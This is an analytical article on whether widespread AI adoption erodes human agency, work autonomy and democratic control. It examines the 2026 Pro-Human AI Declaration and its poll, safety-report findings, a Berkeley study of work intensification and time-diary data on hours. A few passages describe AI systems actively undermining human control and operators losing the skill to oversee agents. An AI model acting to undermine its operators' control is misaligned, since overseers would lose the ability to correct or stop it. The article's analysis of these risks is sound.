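# Loss of human agency and democratic control as risks of widespread AI adoption

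## What is claimed: work, social connection and self-government

Researchers, campaigners and official bodies expect the widespread use of artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a loss of human agency and of democratic control. Human agency is people's ability, alone or together, to form their own aims and act on them effectively. Democratic control is citizens' power, through elections, law and public institutions, to decide how AI is used and to reverse those decisions. People who warn of these losses point to changes at work, chatbots that replace human company, and the small number of firms that build the leading systems.

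An older fear about advanced AI is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators do not intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. People can lose agency even when AI systems work as intended. A chatbot may do exactly what its developer built it to do while its user comes to depend on it in a way she would never have chosen. A ministry may buy software that works as specified and discover ten years later that nobody on the staff can do the job without it. Whether such harms make loss of control more likely is an open question.

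### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The clearest joint statement of the claims is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute became widely known in 2023 for an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training their strongest systems for at least six months. The declaration came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, to which the Institute brought about 90 political, religious and labour figures. None of them knew who else would be there until they arrived, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

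Its preamble describes two possible paths. In a "race to replace", AI takes over from humans as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles, while power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. In the other, controllable tools make people more capable and leave them in charge. Only the Institute signs this preamble. The other signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles that follow it, so a teachers' union on the list has not endorsed the forecast about most jobs. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition will need more work.

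The 33 principles fall under five themes: human control of AI systems, the danger of monopoly and concentrated power, the protection of childhood and human relationships, personal liberty and privacy, and the liability of AI companies for harm.

Many of the principles are rules for products and firms, such as labels on AI-generated content, pre-release safety tests for chatbots, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. Four of them directly concern agency and self-government. AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities and local connections. Designers should build systems that empower users rather than "enfeeble" them. AI development must not irreversibly limit "our agency over our future", a danger the drafters call societal lock-in. Neither companies nor governments should decide how AI changes work and public life without democratic support.

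No principle protects employment itself. Work appears in the preamble and again among the matters that need democratic support, but the Institute, not the coalition, predicts that machines will take most jobs.

The coalition is broad. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO, the union federation, did not. The Verge had to correct this point in Nguyen's article. The academics include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

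The Institute invited nobody from the AI industry to New Orleans. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, told Nguyen that this was "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate views tend to dominate any meeting that includes them. The Institute had included industry in 2017, when Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who backed its Asilomar principles for AI research. Javorsky's reason is fair, but the exclusion limits what an outsider can conclude from the consensus. Even the least popular position in the text won the approval of 94% of those present. That is striking agreement between left and right in American politics, but it is weak evidence about AI, since the people best placed to dispute the factual claims were absent. Critics in Silicon Valley and the White House, as Dawn reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026),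 call the Institute's work doomerism that will slow innovation and cede ground to China. Their complaint is about the remedy's effects, and someone could accept it and still believe that the harms are real.

### What the poll measured

The Institute also polled 1,004 likely US voters about the principles, online, on 19 and 20 February 2026. The margin of error was ±4.7 percentage points. The pollsters weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the results, *New Poll* (2026), reports that 80% of voters chose the pro-human vision of AI, 10% chose the alternative and 10% were unsure. Among people who had voted for Kamala Harris, 89% chose the pro-human vision, as did 73% of Trump voters.

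The full wording, given in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), matters because each statement combines several positions. Statement A contains at least six demands: AI should serve people and not replace them, humans should keep real control of powerful systems, society should stop power from concentrating, children and relationships need protection, people should have strong rights over their data, and companies should answer for harm. Statement B combines fast development with few rules, narrow liability and a leading role for markets. Neither statement fits a voter who wants children protected but thinks wide liability would ruin small firms, or one who wants both strict liability and fast deployment. Such voters pick the statement that includes what they care about most, and the pollster counts them as supporting all of it.

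The 80% is the share of voters who prefer one whole package to another, so it doesn't measure support for any single demand. Respondents had already chosen between five narrower pairs of options on parts of the same package, and the pro-oversight side drew between 69% and 77%. The whole package drew more support than any of its parts, as one would expect if different voters favored different items, although the gap between 80% and 77% is well inside the margin of error.

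The answers on individual principles are more informative. Respondents rated each principle on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The table combines the two levels of agreement into one figure and the two levels of disagreement into another.

| Principle | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should not supplant family, friendship, faith communities and local connections | 72% | 16% | 12% |
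| AI systems should empower users, not make them dependent or less capable | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| AI development must not severely limit future options or irreversibly reduce human agency | 72% | 21% | 7% |
| Decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life should require democratic support | 66% | 24% | 10% |

Democratic support, the principle closest to self-government, drew the least agreement of any principle in the first four themes, and almost a quarter of voters had no view on it. None of these items mentions a trade-off, which is a weakness, because people can easily agree that AI should not replace friendship when agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up.

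The Institute's pairs are also limited because they offer no middle option. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan, supposing that the AI tool had proved more accurate, 81% wanted AI and a human together, 14% wanted the human alone and 3% wanted the AI alone. The same poll asked a single-issue question about work, and 70% expected advances in AI to reduce the number of job opportunities.

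The Institute drew its respondents from web panels, whose members sign up to take surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adults from a probability-based panel, which recruits members by random selection. The margin of error can be interpreted in the standard way for a probability-based sample, but for a web panel it depends on whether the weighting has corrected for differences between people who sign up and the wider population.

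Even so, it is unlikely that most voters secretly favour Statement B, because the margin is large and holds in both parties. But the poll measures what people want, while the claims at issue are about what AI does to them. Even if 70 per cent of the public expect job losses, they could be wrong. Polls could provide indirect evidence of weak democratic control if they showed that large majorities kept asking for a specific rule and never got it. The Institute makes a similar argument when it contrasts what Americans want with what they are getting, but measuring that gap requires a question about a specific rule.

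### An evidence review on the same ground

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published a month before the Declaration, covers some of the same subjects but makes no policy recommendations. It is the second edition of a series that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

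Bengio chairs the Report, Russell and Acemoglu are senior advisers to it, and all three signed the Declaration. Industry was excluded in New Orleans, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on drafts of the Report as reviewers. So where the Report is more guarded than the Declaration, the reason is probably the kind of document it is rather than a difference in convictions.

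Bengio and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean self-rule, in which a person sets goals that fit her own values and can act on them. They divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency, in their narrower use of the word, is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence, by which they mean understanding, planning and self-regulation, supports both.

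Bengio and colleagues cite some measurements of competence. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. In a survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. In an experiment on automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These findings fit the concern about enfeeblement in the Declaration, but they are narrow, and Bengio and colleagues call research on AI and critical thinking nascent.

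The evidence on relationships is mixed. Some studies associate heavy use of AI companions, chatbots that developers design for emotional engagement, with more loneliness and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 700 million weekly users, that would be roughly a million people.

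The Report says little about self-government. It mentions the possibility that losses of individual autonomy could add up across economic, political and social systems until they set off wider effects, but calls this "highly speculative". The 2026 edition also narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left many broader social effects to a United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. That panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) has separate chapters on human rights, information and democracy, and on autonomy. The Declaration is equally firm about skills, friendship and democratic authority, although the strength of the evidence differs greatly among the three.

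Academic reviews can make claims look better supported than they are. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, lists eroded skills, lost autonomy and weaker social bonds as recurring themes in the literature. A theme can recur because many teams have measured the same effect, or because many researchers share a worry and cite one another. Much of the material in the review is worded as risk ("may reduce", "risks eroding"), which suggests the second explanation.

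### Agency and delegation

Individual agency is a person's ability to form an aim and act on it. Collective agency is the ability of a group, such as a family, a union or an electorate, to settle on a common aim and carry it out. Democratic control is collective agency at the scale of a state.

AI can help each person who uses it and still leave the group worse off. Suppose every applicant for a job uses AI to write a better cover letter. Employers can then no longer use the letters to tell applicants apart, and any applicant who goes back to writing her own falls behind. Everyone chose freely to use AI, but only a joint decision or a new rule from employers could undo the result.

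The example also shows why the amount of work people hand to machines is a poor measure of lost agency. People exercise agency when they delegate a task, provided they choose to do so and can take the task back. A driver who follows a navigation app through an unfamiliar city has given up nothing he wanted to keep. He would lose agency if someone else made that choice for him, or if he could no longer go back to finding his own way.

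Choice and reversibility are separate conditions, and one can fail without the other. An employer who orders staff to use an AI tool has imposed it, but the next manager can drop it. A hospital may willingly adopt AI for detecting tumours, then find the decision hard to reverse because it has let its doctors' unaided skill lapse. The worst combination would be a state that replaced its officials with a supplier's system against its citizens' wishes and could no longer function without it. This is what the Declaration means by lock-in, and there is less data on it than on the other cases.

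Both conditions come in degrees. No one forces a freelance designer to use AI, but if her clients now expect the speed it brings, she loses income by refusing. Reversibility is even harder to judge over a short period. A 6% drop in unaided detection after three months could be a temporary lapse that a few weeks of practice would reverse, or the start of a lasting decline. Bengio and colleagues identify this as a main difficulty for policymakers, who have to distinguish temporary adjustment from persistent change with almost no long-term studies. They also caution that users delegate to AI because it is convenient and practical, and that a ban on delegation would remove those benefits too.

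### Three claims and what would test them

The claims about work, social connection and self-government are separate, and any one of them could be true while the others are false. Campaigners tend to present them as a single story about AI replacing people.

The claim about work has two versions. The first is that AI removes jobs. Evidence for it would be employment or pay that falls after adoption in jobs where people actually use AI, compared with similar jobs where they do not. A gap that opened before adoption, or that followed interest rates or a hiring slump, would count against the claim. The second version is that workers keep their jobs but lose control over them through work intensification, meaning more effort, a faster pace, wider duties or longer hours in the same job. Evidence for it would be people who do more than they did before AI arrived and cannot return to the old pace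 without a penalty. Workers who finish early, or who take on extra tasks out of interest and drop them at will, would count against it. Longer hours alone do not settle the question, since some people work longer on things they care about.

For social connection, the main difficulty is telling cause from effect. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, in which case heavy users would be lonelier than light users even if chatbots had no effect on them. The claim gains support if people randomly assigned to use chatbots more end up lonelier, or see their friends less, than people assigned to use them less, and if the difference lasts. It loses support if the two groups end up the same or the group assigned to more use does better. Dependence should be measured separately, because a person can keep all her friends and still rely on a chatbot more than she would want to on reflection.

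The claim about self-government is the hardest to test because it concerns a whole political system. The most direct evidence for it would be a case in which an elected body decides to restrict or withdraw some use of AI but can't, because the staff who knew the old method have left, the supplier refuses, or too much of the economy depends on the system. Proof that a few firms can shift political opinion through their chatbots without voters noticing would be weaker evidence, since citizens who don't form their own views don't fully govern themselves. Evidence against the claim would be ordinary cases in which a government restricts a use of AI, firms comply, and a later government changes the rule again with tolerable disruption. A fair test also needs a baseline, because AI can have eroded democratic control only if there was more of it before, and voters had little say over the design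 of search engines and social networks.

### Four kinds of evidence

Research on these claims uses four main methods.

Ethnography means watching people where they live or work, often for months, and interviewing them. It is the best method for finding out how a change comes about, because a researcher in an office can notice that someone has begun to answer messages over lunch and ask why. But there is usually no comparison group, so the researcher cannot tell how common the change is or whether the office would have grown busier anyway.

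Observational data cover many more people, but in much less detail. Economists often rely on AI exposure, a score for how far an occupation's tasks overlap with what AI can do, and compare occupations with high and low scores before and after a date such as the release of ChatGPT. The score does not record whether a worker uses AI, so a translator who has never opened a chatbot gets the same score as one who works with it all day. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers use such proxies because data on actual use by occupation are scarce. Exposed occupations also have other things in common, especially office work, and any of these may explain a difference. Logs of chatbot conversations, which are also observational data, record actual use but not the rest of the user's life.

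A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so researchers can read differences between the conditions as effects. This deals with the problem of lonely people choosing chatbots, but it covers only what the experimenter assigns. In the experiment with 2,784 participants, those who thought well of AI also corrected fewer of its errors. That finding is a correlation, because an experimenter can vary the effort a correction takes but can hardly assign attitudes at random. Trials also tend to be short, and nobody can assign one half of a country to live with AI and the other half to live without it.

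Theorists use formal models to study some questions that trials cannot answer. They write down assumptions about who holds power and how decisions are made, then derive what follows. Such a model can show that a few modest-looking assumptions are enough for people to lose influence, or that a popular argument needs an unstated premise. It doesn't establish that the assumptions are true of any actual society. The claim about self-government relies more on models and arguments than the other claims do, which is a reason to hold it with less confidence but not to dismiss it.

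### Whose control, and over what

The word "control" covers three relationships in this debate, each a matter of degree: a person's control over her own choices, the control that operators (the companies and staff who run an AI system) have over the system, and the public's control over the operators.

Success in one does not bring success in the others. A company might run a perfectly obedient system and answer to no one, so its operators would have control without the public having any. A well-regulated company might lose control of a system it built in full compliance with the law. The Declaration's first theme, keeping humans in charge, does not distinguish between these kinds of control. One of its principles requires a mechanism that lets human operators promptly shut down a powerful system, and a company with a working off-switch and no regulator would satisfy it. When 77% of the Institute's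 respondents agreed that AI must stay under human control, some may have pictured an engineer at a switch and others a vote in Congress. The 2026 dispute over who should set the pace of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is largely about this difference.

Some arguments connect the three. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for severe cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine control, from a passive form, in which broad adoption undermines it because people rely too much on AI for important decisions. The passive form is similar to gradual disempowerment, in which humans could lose influence step by step without any AI seizing power.

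*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) builds on an observation the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. The more an automated system can do, the less its human operator practises the task and follows what is going on, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. According to the paper, daily reliance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, wears down the skills needed to oversee them, and newcomers may never acquire those skills. If that is right, the loss of individual competence also weakens operators' control of the system.

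The mechanism is plausible, and the fall in doctors' unaided tumour detection fits its first step. The rest is mostly inference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but reduced connectivity while writing an essay is very different from failing to stop a malfunctioning agent. Researchers could test the mechanism directly by comparing operators who had relied on an agent for many months with equally qualified operators who had not. They would hide faults in the agent's work and count how many each group caught and corrected. If the long-term users caught fewer, that would be real evidence of a connection between everyday dependence and loss of control. But they might catch more, because they would know how the agent usually behaves.

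## The eight-month study of work at one technology company

Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley, and Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student there, conducted the best-known study of work intensification. They studied a US technology firm with about 200 employees for eight months in 2025 and concluded that AI tools had "consistently intensified" work at the company. Harvard Business Review, a magazine for managers, published their article, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, in February 2026.

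The company paid for subscriptions to commercial AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. The researchers observed the office two days a week from April to December, roughly 70 days in all. Ye sat in on meetings, joined everyday conversations and watched how people moved between tasks. Both researchers also followed the company's internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations. Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that she had asked people to walk her through their workflows and tell her what they now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before.

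They began with no fixed hypothesis about whether AI adds to work or reduces it. The pattern emerged as Ye watched and talked to people, so it is less likely that she found overwork because she was looking for it. But the same observations both suggested the idea and support it, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

### Three ways in which work grew

Ranganathan and Ye call the first change "task expansion". Designers and product managers began to write code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. AI filled gaps in their knowledge and corrected their mistakes as they worked, so they depended less on colleagues. People described this as "just trying things", but over time they absorbed work that might once have justified a new hire.

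Engineers spent more time reviewing and correcting code that colleagues had produced by "vibe-coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting AI write it. They also finished changes to the shared code that others had left half done. They gave much of this help informally, in chat threads or at someone's desk.

The second change was that work spread into breaks and evenings. Some workers described sending a "quick last prompt" before leaving their desks so that the AI could carry on without them. Many typed instructions to it over lunch, during meetings or while a file loaded. This rarely felt like extra work, because writing a line to a chatbot is close to chatting. Some realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them.

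The third was multitasking. A worker might write code by hand while AI generated an alternative version, or run several AI agents at once. Workers also revived tasks they had long put off, because the AI could handle them in the background. Having what they called a "partner" gave them a sense of momentum, but they kept switching their attention to check its output.

The evidence is probably strongest for task expansion, since a designer's code and an engineer's corrections leave a record. An observer in the office can also see someone working in three windows at once. Evening work is harder to observe because Ye could not watch people at home, and private prompts don't appear in company chat channels. This part of the account must therefore rest largely on what workers remembered and chose to tell her.

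### The proposed loop

Ranganathan and Ye describe these changes as a cycle. AI speeds up certain tasks, and as fast work becomes visible and normal, people come to expect it, even if no manager has asked for it. They rely on AI more to keep up, which leads them to attempt more kinds of work and makes the working day fuller and denser. Ye told Counts that greater capability leads to more output, then higher expectations, then pressure to expand further, until "what was once extra effort becomes standard performance".

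Some of these steps have direct support. Ye saw people take on wider tasks, and many workers told her they were doing more at once and felt more pressure than before they used AI. The causal links between the steps are inferences. People may have used AI more over the months because they were struggling to keep up, or because the tools improved greatly during 2025. They also could have taken on wider tasks without rising expectations. The researchers say this began because AI made unfamiliar work feel possible, so a designer could start coding out of curiosity without being behind on anything.

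The two explanations may apply at different times, with curiosity starting the process and pressure sustaining it. Ye suggests something like this when she says the expansion feels exciting at first and expectations then gradually reset. A timeline of when people took up new tasks, when colleagues began to count on them and when their use of AI rose would help to confirm this. Eight months of field notes and messages might contain enough to build one, but Ranganathan and Ye have not published one.

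Gizmodo's *Researchers Studied Work Habits in a Heavily AI-Pilled Workplace. They Sound Hellish* also raises some doubt about the first step, suggesting that the workers' sense of being more productive may have been an illusion. Ranganathan and Ye did not report any measurement of output that would rule this out. But the loop could still operate even if the workers were mistaken, because colleagues respond to the activity they see. If a designer produces three prototypes in a week, the team may start to expect three a week, whether or not any of them is useful.

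### Hours, burnout, quality and turnover

The article has no figures for total working hours, burnout, work quality or staff turnover.

Ranganathan and Ye write that employees "extended work into more hours of the day". This describes how work was spread over the day, not how much employees worked in total. Someone who prompts an AI at nine in the evening may have taken an hour off at four. One engineer told them, "You don't work less. You just work the same amount or even more." This is good evidence that the time saved did not become free time for this engineer, but it leaves open whether the engineer's total hours rose. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) covers vendor data on longer workday spans among AI users at many other companies, but these data do not establish the cause.

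The researchers mostly present burnout as a risk. They write that workload creep "can" lead to fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions, although in one passage they call fatigue and burnout "the cumulative effect" on workers, without the "can". They report no burnout questionnaire or count of sick days, but they did hear milder complaints. Ye told Counts that she was most surprised by a contrast in how people talked about their work. People spoke of momentum when they described prompting and experimenting, but when they looked back over their work as a whole, some described feeling "busier, more stretched, or less able to fully disconnect". She said this different tone "sometimes" emerged.

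The nearest thing to evidence about quality is the engineers' extra reviewing, which shows that some AI-assisted code arrived in poor shape. But review is meant to catch bad code, and without AI the designers might have written no code at all. It is unknown whether the finished product got worse. The researchers write that an early surge in productivity can give way to turnover, but they do not describe anyone quitting.

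Press coverage dropped some of these cautions. The headline of ITPro's *AI isn't making work easier, it's intensifying it* states that teams are "now facing" higher levels of burnout, but the text describes this as a risk. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, wrote that the researchers "found" that a focus on productivity could potentially lower the quality of work, which makes a prediction sound like a result. ITPro also reported that the researchers followed 200 workers, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called it a study of 200 employees, but 200 is the size of the whole company. Even if every interview was with a different person, the 40-odd interviews would cover only about a fifth of the staff.

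### One company without a comparison group

Like most ethnographers, Ranganathan and Ye had no comparison group, and a product launch, a hiring freeze or fear of layoffs could also have made people busier in 2025. An anonymous employee of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, quoted by Gizmodo from the newsletter Blood in the Machine, said that staff "have been encouraged" to take on more work per person by working harder and sometimes longer. An observer at such a company would see busier employees using AI a lot, but pressure from management would be a large part of the cause.

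The workers' comparisons with the time before AI help a little, but they come from memory. The researchers also give no counts, only words like "many," "some" and "several," so a reader can't tell whether a pattern held for thirty people or six.

Because AI use was optional, Ranganathan and Ye could have compared heavy users with people who hardly touched the tools, but they don't report how the light users fared. That comparison would have been imperfect, because people who take up AI eagerly may work long hours anyway. A reader made this objection in a comment on Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding*, arguing that today's power users are ambitious early adopters who are excited about the technology. The objection applies most to the social media testimonials that fill much of that article, and less to Ye's observations of ordinary staff across several departments. Still, a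 technology company that buys AI subscriptions for its employees may well attract enthusiasts.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other kinds of work. Gizmodo doubts that a hospital receptionist or a school administrator would welcome AI tools if using them meant taking on other people's duties. Such workers may also have less room to expand their jobs, because a receptionist deals with the patients who arrive, while a software company always has another feature that AI can help build.

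Evidence for task expansion elsewhere is mixed. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with AI but showed no detectable change in their mix of tasks. This is evidence against treating task expansion as a general law, but it does not refute what Ye saw, since an average over many workers can hide large changes among a few. According to the same paper, AI changes the composition of work in some cases and only its volume in others, depending on what the tool does.

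Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) partly supports the Berkeley account. The company's researchers conducted 66 interviews across 58 businesses that use its Claude models. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which fits Ranganathan and Ye's remark about work that might otherwise have justified extra headcount. However, Anthropic sells the product and interviewed its own customers. With about one interview per company, its researchers would also have had trouble detecting habits such as lunchtime prompting, which workers in the Berkeley study noticed only in hindsight.

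Ranganathan and Ye's only stated caveat is that their study is "in-progress research". They do not discuss the limits of studying one company, either in the article or in Ye's interview with Counts. As of late 2026, they do not appear to have published a working paper with a fuller account of their methods. Without one, outsiders cannot check how the researchers chose their interviewees or whether some interviewees described finishing early and going home.

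The article's title is therefore much broader than its evidence. The study gives a believable account of how work can grow when staff have free access to AI, an endless supply of tasks and no shared sense of when to stop.

### Voluntary overwork

Ranganathan and Ye found that workers did more "on their own initiative". It is harder to say whether people can lose agency through work they chose to take on than through a tool their employer imposed.

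There is a good case that these workers lose nothing. A designer who used to wait for an engineer can now build her own prototype and act on more of her aims. Many workers found the extra work rewarding in itself. Nat Eliason, an entrepreneur quoted in Transformer, wrote, "I have NEVER worked this hard, nor had this much fun with work."

In economic theory, long hours can also be a sensible choice. Harford (2026), in *What if AI just makes us work harder?*, imagines a freelance programmer, paid by results, who can suddenly do ten hours' work in two. She might work less because she can now earn enough in less time (the income effect), or more because each extra hour brings in more than it used to (the substitution effect). Theory alone doesn't settle which effect is stronger, so if she still works ten hours a day, she may simply prefer the money. The argument applies less well to employees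 on a fixed salary, who don't automatically earn more when they produce more. They would need another reason to keep working long hours, such as enjoyment, hope of promotion or fear for their jobs.

The opposite answer starts from the fear of losing one's job. Harford imagines a company that is about to sack nine out of ten of its programmers and keep the rest to manage the AI agents. Each programmer then has to show that she can out-code her colleagues. No one has ordered her to work late, but she risks her job if she stops. Transformer cites as a precedent the "autonomy paradox", a term used in a 2013 paper on constant connectivity. A phone that lets one person work from anywhere gives her more freedom, but when everyone has one, colleagues expect everyone to be reachable.

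People can also work more than they planned when nobody is competing with them. Every's *AI Was Supposed to Free My Time. It Consumed It* (2026) describes a Friday afternoon that its writer set aside to configure an AI assistant, with other plans for the evening. Twelve hours later, the writer had used the assistant to rewrite two essays and rebuild a website, and tried to go to sleep at about 1 a.m. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that the "palpable sense of potential work" gnaws at him, and that he sets research agents to work before he goes hiking or plays with his toddler. A person who intends to stop and repeatedly doesn't has lost some agency. A single late night is weak evidence of this, though, since people also stay up late with novels and don't regret it. It matters more whether they would endorse the habit on reflection and whether they could drop it.

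At the company the Berkeley researchers studied, the engineers have a stronger claim than the designers to have lost control over their work. The designers chose to try coding, but as far as the article shows, the engineers did not choose to spend more of their time correcting the results. Describing the company's AI use as voluntary hides the unplanned work that the designers' experiments created for the engineers.

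The study doesn't show whether most of the other workers could return to the old pace without a penalty. Ye's remark that extra effort becomes standard performance suggests that many could not, but she and Ranganathan describe nobody who slowed down and was penalized for it. Some people in the office could probably slow down safely while others could not, and this may have changed for the same person between April and December.

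### The proposed "AI practice"

Ranganathan and Ye do not think companies can leave the problem to individual self-control. They propose an "AI practice", a set of norms about how people use AI, when they should stop and how far their work should expand. It has three parts:

- **Intentional pauses.** Before a team makes a major decision final, for example, it would have to state one counterargument and one explicit link to the organisation's goals.
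- **Sequencing.** Teams would batch notifications that aren't urgent, hold updates until a natural break and protect periods of uninterrupted work, so that people don't react to each AI output as it arrives.
- **Human grounding.** Companies would set aside time for check-ins and conversation, since work with AI can become solitary.

The researchers report no trial of any of these practices. They write that pauses would not slow work overall and that sequencing lets teams maintain their throughput, but these are predictions that a company with deadlines would want to see tested.

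A survey by Boston Consulting Group gives some indirect support to the idea that AI norms help. It found more mental fatigue and information overload among workers who constantly supervise several AI tools, a condition the researchers named "AI brain fry" (Fortune, 2026). McGraw Hill's *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (2026) adds that employees reported less of it when their managers were intentional about AI use. But managers who think carefully about AI probably also plan workloads well and notice when people are tired, so the survey can't show that the AI norms made the difference. A company could find out more by introducing the practice in some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others and comparing their hours, errors and ability to switch off.

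The proposal also only partly addresses the problem the study diagnoses. If rising expectations drive the loop, a team can batch its notifications and still be expected to deliver more each month. The definition of an AI practice includes norms on how far work should expand, but none of the three concrete measures caps workloads, gives engineers time for the extra reviewing or sets a point at which added tasks should lead to a new hire.

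Harford suggests a more structural remedy, in which AI agents could help workers hand over to one another. The economist Claudia Goldin uses the term "greedy jobs" for roles, such as those in corporate law, that pay disproportionately well for long hours and constant availability. She contrasts them with well-paid work in pharmacy or veterinary medicine, where employers have designed jobs and IT systems so that one qualified person can hand over to another and go home. Easier handovers would relieve the pressure on each worker more directly than a pause would, because the work could continue without her.

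Ranganathan and Ye's remedy would also leave employers to write most of the rules. Josh Cardoz of the learning company Sponge, an adviser whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, agrees that change has to come from the top but wants leaders to encourage employees' input on AI strategy. Employees would still only be consulted. They would have more control over their work if they could negotiate a limit on their duties, or refuse to review a colleague's AI-generated code, than if their employer scheduled their pauses.

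## Working hours and jobs beyond one company

Time diaries can show whether working hours have grown across a country, which interviews at a single technology company can't. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, analysed the diaries of about 124,000 Americans from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations with high AI exposure worked longer and had less leisure than others, and the gap widened after the release of ChatGPT. In the December 2025 draft, the difference in the ChatGPT comparison is 3.75 hours a week, nearly half a working day. This is large given that most workers had not used the technology at work by the end of 2023, so it matters how the figure was calculated.

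### From diaries to exposure scores

The diaries come from the American Time Use Survey, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics conducts every year with about 11,200 people. An interviewer interviews each person once about the previous day, covering it in 15-minute intervals. Jiang and colleagues set aside seven hours a day for basic needs such as sleep and meals, then sorted the activities into work, leisure and everything else. They multiplied each person's day by seven to get a weekly figure.

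Someone whose diary covers a day off is counted as working zero hours a week, and someone whose diary covers a ten-hour shift is counted as working seventy. Such errors largely cancel out over thousands of people, but they make small samples noisy. The average respondent worked 35.2 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 30.4. The researchers left out the technology sector because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than people who build it.

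The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues gave each occupation a score for its exposure to AI. They started with about 900,000 AI-related US patents granted between 2000 and 2023 and kept the most heavily cited 1% from each year. They took each occupation's task descriptions from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database. They then paired each patent with every occupation from the same year, 8.6 million pairs in all, and had an OpenAI model rate the overlap in each pair from 1 to 10. An occupation's exposure is the sum of its ratings over five years of patents, converted to a rank from 1 to 100. Computer managers and management analysts rank near the top, and dancers, barbers and meat packers near the bottom.

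The model also classified whether each patent would complement the occupation's tasks, substitute for them or do neither. It classified 77% of the pairings as complementary. Bank tellers and data entry keyers have high exposure but low complementarity, so the patents close to their jobs tend to replace what they do.

"AI" has a broad meaning in these scores. The influential patents that Jiang and colleagues single out include Microsoft's text auto-completion from 2002, Apple's multi-touch gestures from 2013 and a doorbell communication system from 2015. The results for the full twenty years are mostly about software of this kind and provide little evidence about chatbots.

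### ChatGPT as a shock

To study generative AI, Jiang and colleagues used the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a natural experiment. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have planned for it, so a sudden change in hours afterwards is less likely to reflect decisions that workers and employers had already made. Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in hours from 2022 to 2023 in highly exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones. If everyone worked an hour more in 2023 because the economy was busy, that hour cancels out in the comparison.

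This part of the study uses a different exposure score, which Eisfeldt and colleagues built in 2023 by having a language model judge which tasks people could do more effectively with ChatGPT. In simplified form, the equation is:

weekly hours = β × (exposure rank × 2023) + personal characteristics + fixed effects

The term "2023" equals one for diaries from that year and zero for diaries from 2022. Personal characteristics include age, education and number of children. The fixed effects remove constant differences between occupations and the effects of anything that happened to a whole state or industry in a given year. The coefficient β is the number of extra weekly hours in 2023 for each step up the exposure ranking. For work, β is 0.075, so moving 50 steps from the 25th percentile to the 75th corresponds to 3.75 more hours of work a week. The same move corresponds to 3.85 fewer hours of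 leisure.

The long panel, which covers all twenty years and uses the patent score, gives smaller figures. The results also changed between drafts. The table compares the December 2025 draft with the one Jiang and colleagues circulated in February 2025. All figures are in hours per week, for a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure.

| Comparison | February 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
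| ChatGPT comparison, 2022–2023: work | +3.15 | +3.75 |
| ChatGPT comparison, 2022–2023: leisure | −3.20 | −3.85 |
| Long panel, between occupations: work | +2.20 | +2.25 |
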